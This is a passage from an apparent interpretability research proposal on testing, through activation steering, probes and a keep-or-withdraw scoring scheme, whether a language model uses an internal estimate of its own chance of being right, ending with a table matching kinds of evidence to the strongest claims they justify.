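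Researchers steer the model at the newline after its answer, then ask it to keep or withdraw the answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a withdrawn one earns nothing, so the model should keep any answer whose chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 0.6 for a penalty of 1.5 and 0.8 for a penalty of 4. If steering raises the model's estimate that its answer is right from 0.5 to 0.7, the model should start keeping the answer at the smaller penalty but still withdraw it at the larger one.

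A greater general tendency to keep answers could produce the same choices, so the researchers also ask the model, in separate prompts, how confident it is and which answers a human should check. If its confidence has increased, it should report a higher number and flag fewer answers for checking, by amounts that fit the change in how often it withdraws answers.

Steering should leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. The model should choose the same answer when the researchers repeat the question under steering. Its accuracy on unrelated tasks, reply length, refusals of dangerous requests, and reports of difficulty and familiarity should also stay the same.

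The use claim loses its support if only withdrawals change, if the answers change, or if steering along the difficulty or familiarity direction works just as well. Finding no effect would also count against it, but only after the researchers have tried several layers and positions, because the model may contain a copy of the signal elsewhere.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between causal relevance and causal role. Changing a component may alter behaviour without revealing what the component does. For example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once because the sudden change disrupts downstream circuits, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component supposedly does, then predicting which quantities should change and which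 shouldn't.

They also argue that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. In the study proposed here, the layer, the token position, the grader, the wording of the reports and the cut-offs for conflict cases could affect the result. Researchers should fix these choices in advance, then repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives. If the peer-probe lead appears at only one of ten layers, the conclusion should be limited to that layer rather than extended to the whole model.

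The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence would justify. The claim in the last row also requires the results in all the rows above it.

| Evidence | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| A probe beats chance on new questions | Correctness is decodable from the activations. |
| It also beats classifiers given only the text | The activations make information about correctness available that those classifiers miss. |
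| It also beats probes on matched copies that learned different facts | Some of that information is specific to this model. |
| It agrees with reports and sampling among equally difficult questions, and less well with familiarity | The score behaves more like confidence than like difficulty or familiarity. |
| It ranks firmly learned false answers above doubtful true ones | The score tracks how strongly the model favours its answer, not whether the answer is true. |
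| Without refitting, it gives similar scores at equal sampling agreement | The score means roughly the same thing in the domains tested. |
| Steering along its direction changes how often the model withdraws answers | The direction affects whether the model commits to an answer. |
| Steering changes withdrawals, stated confidence and requests for checking by matching amounts, and leaves answers and unrelated behaviour intact | The model uses an estimate of its own chance of being right. |
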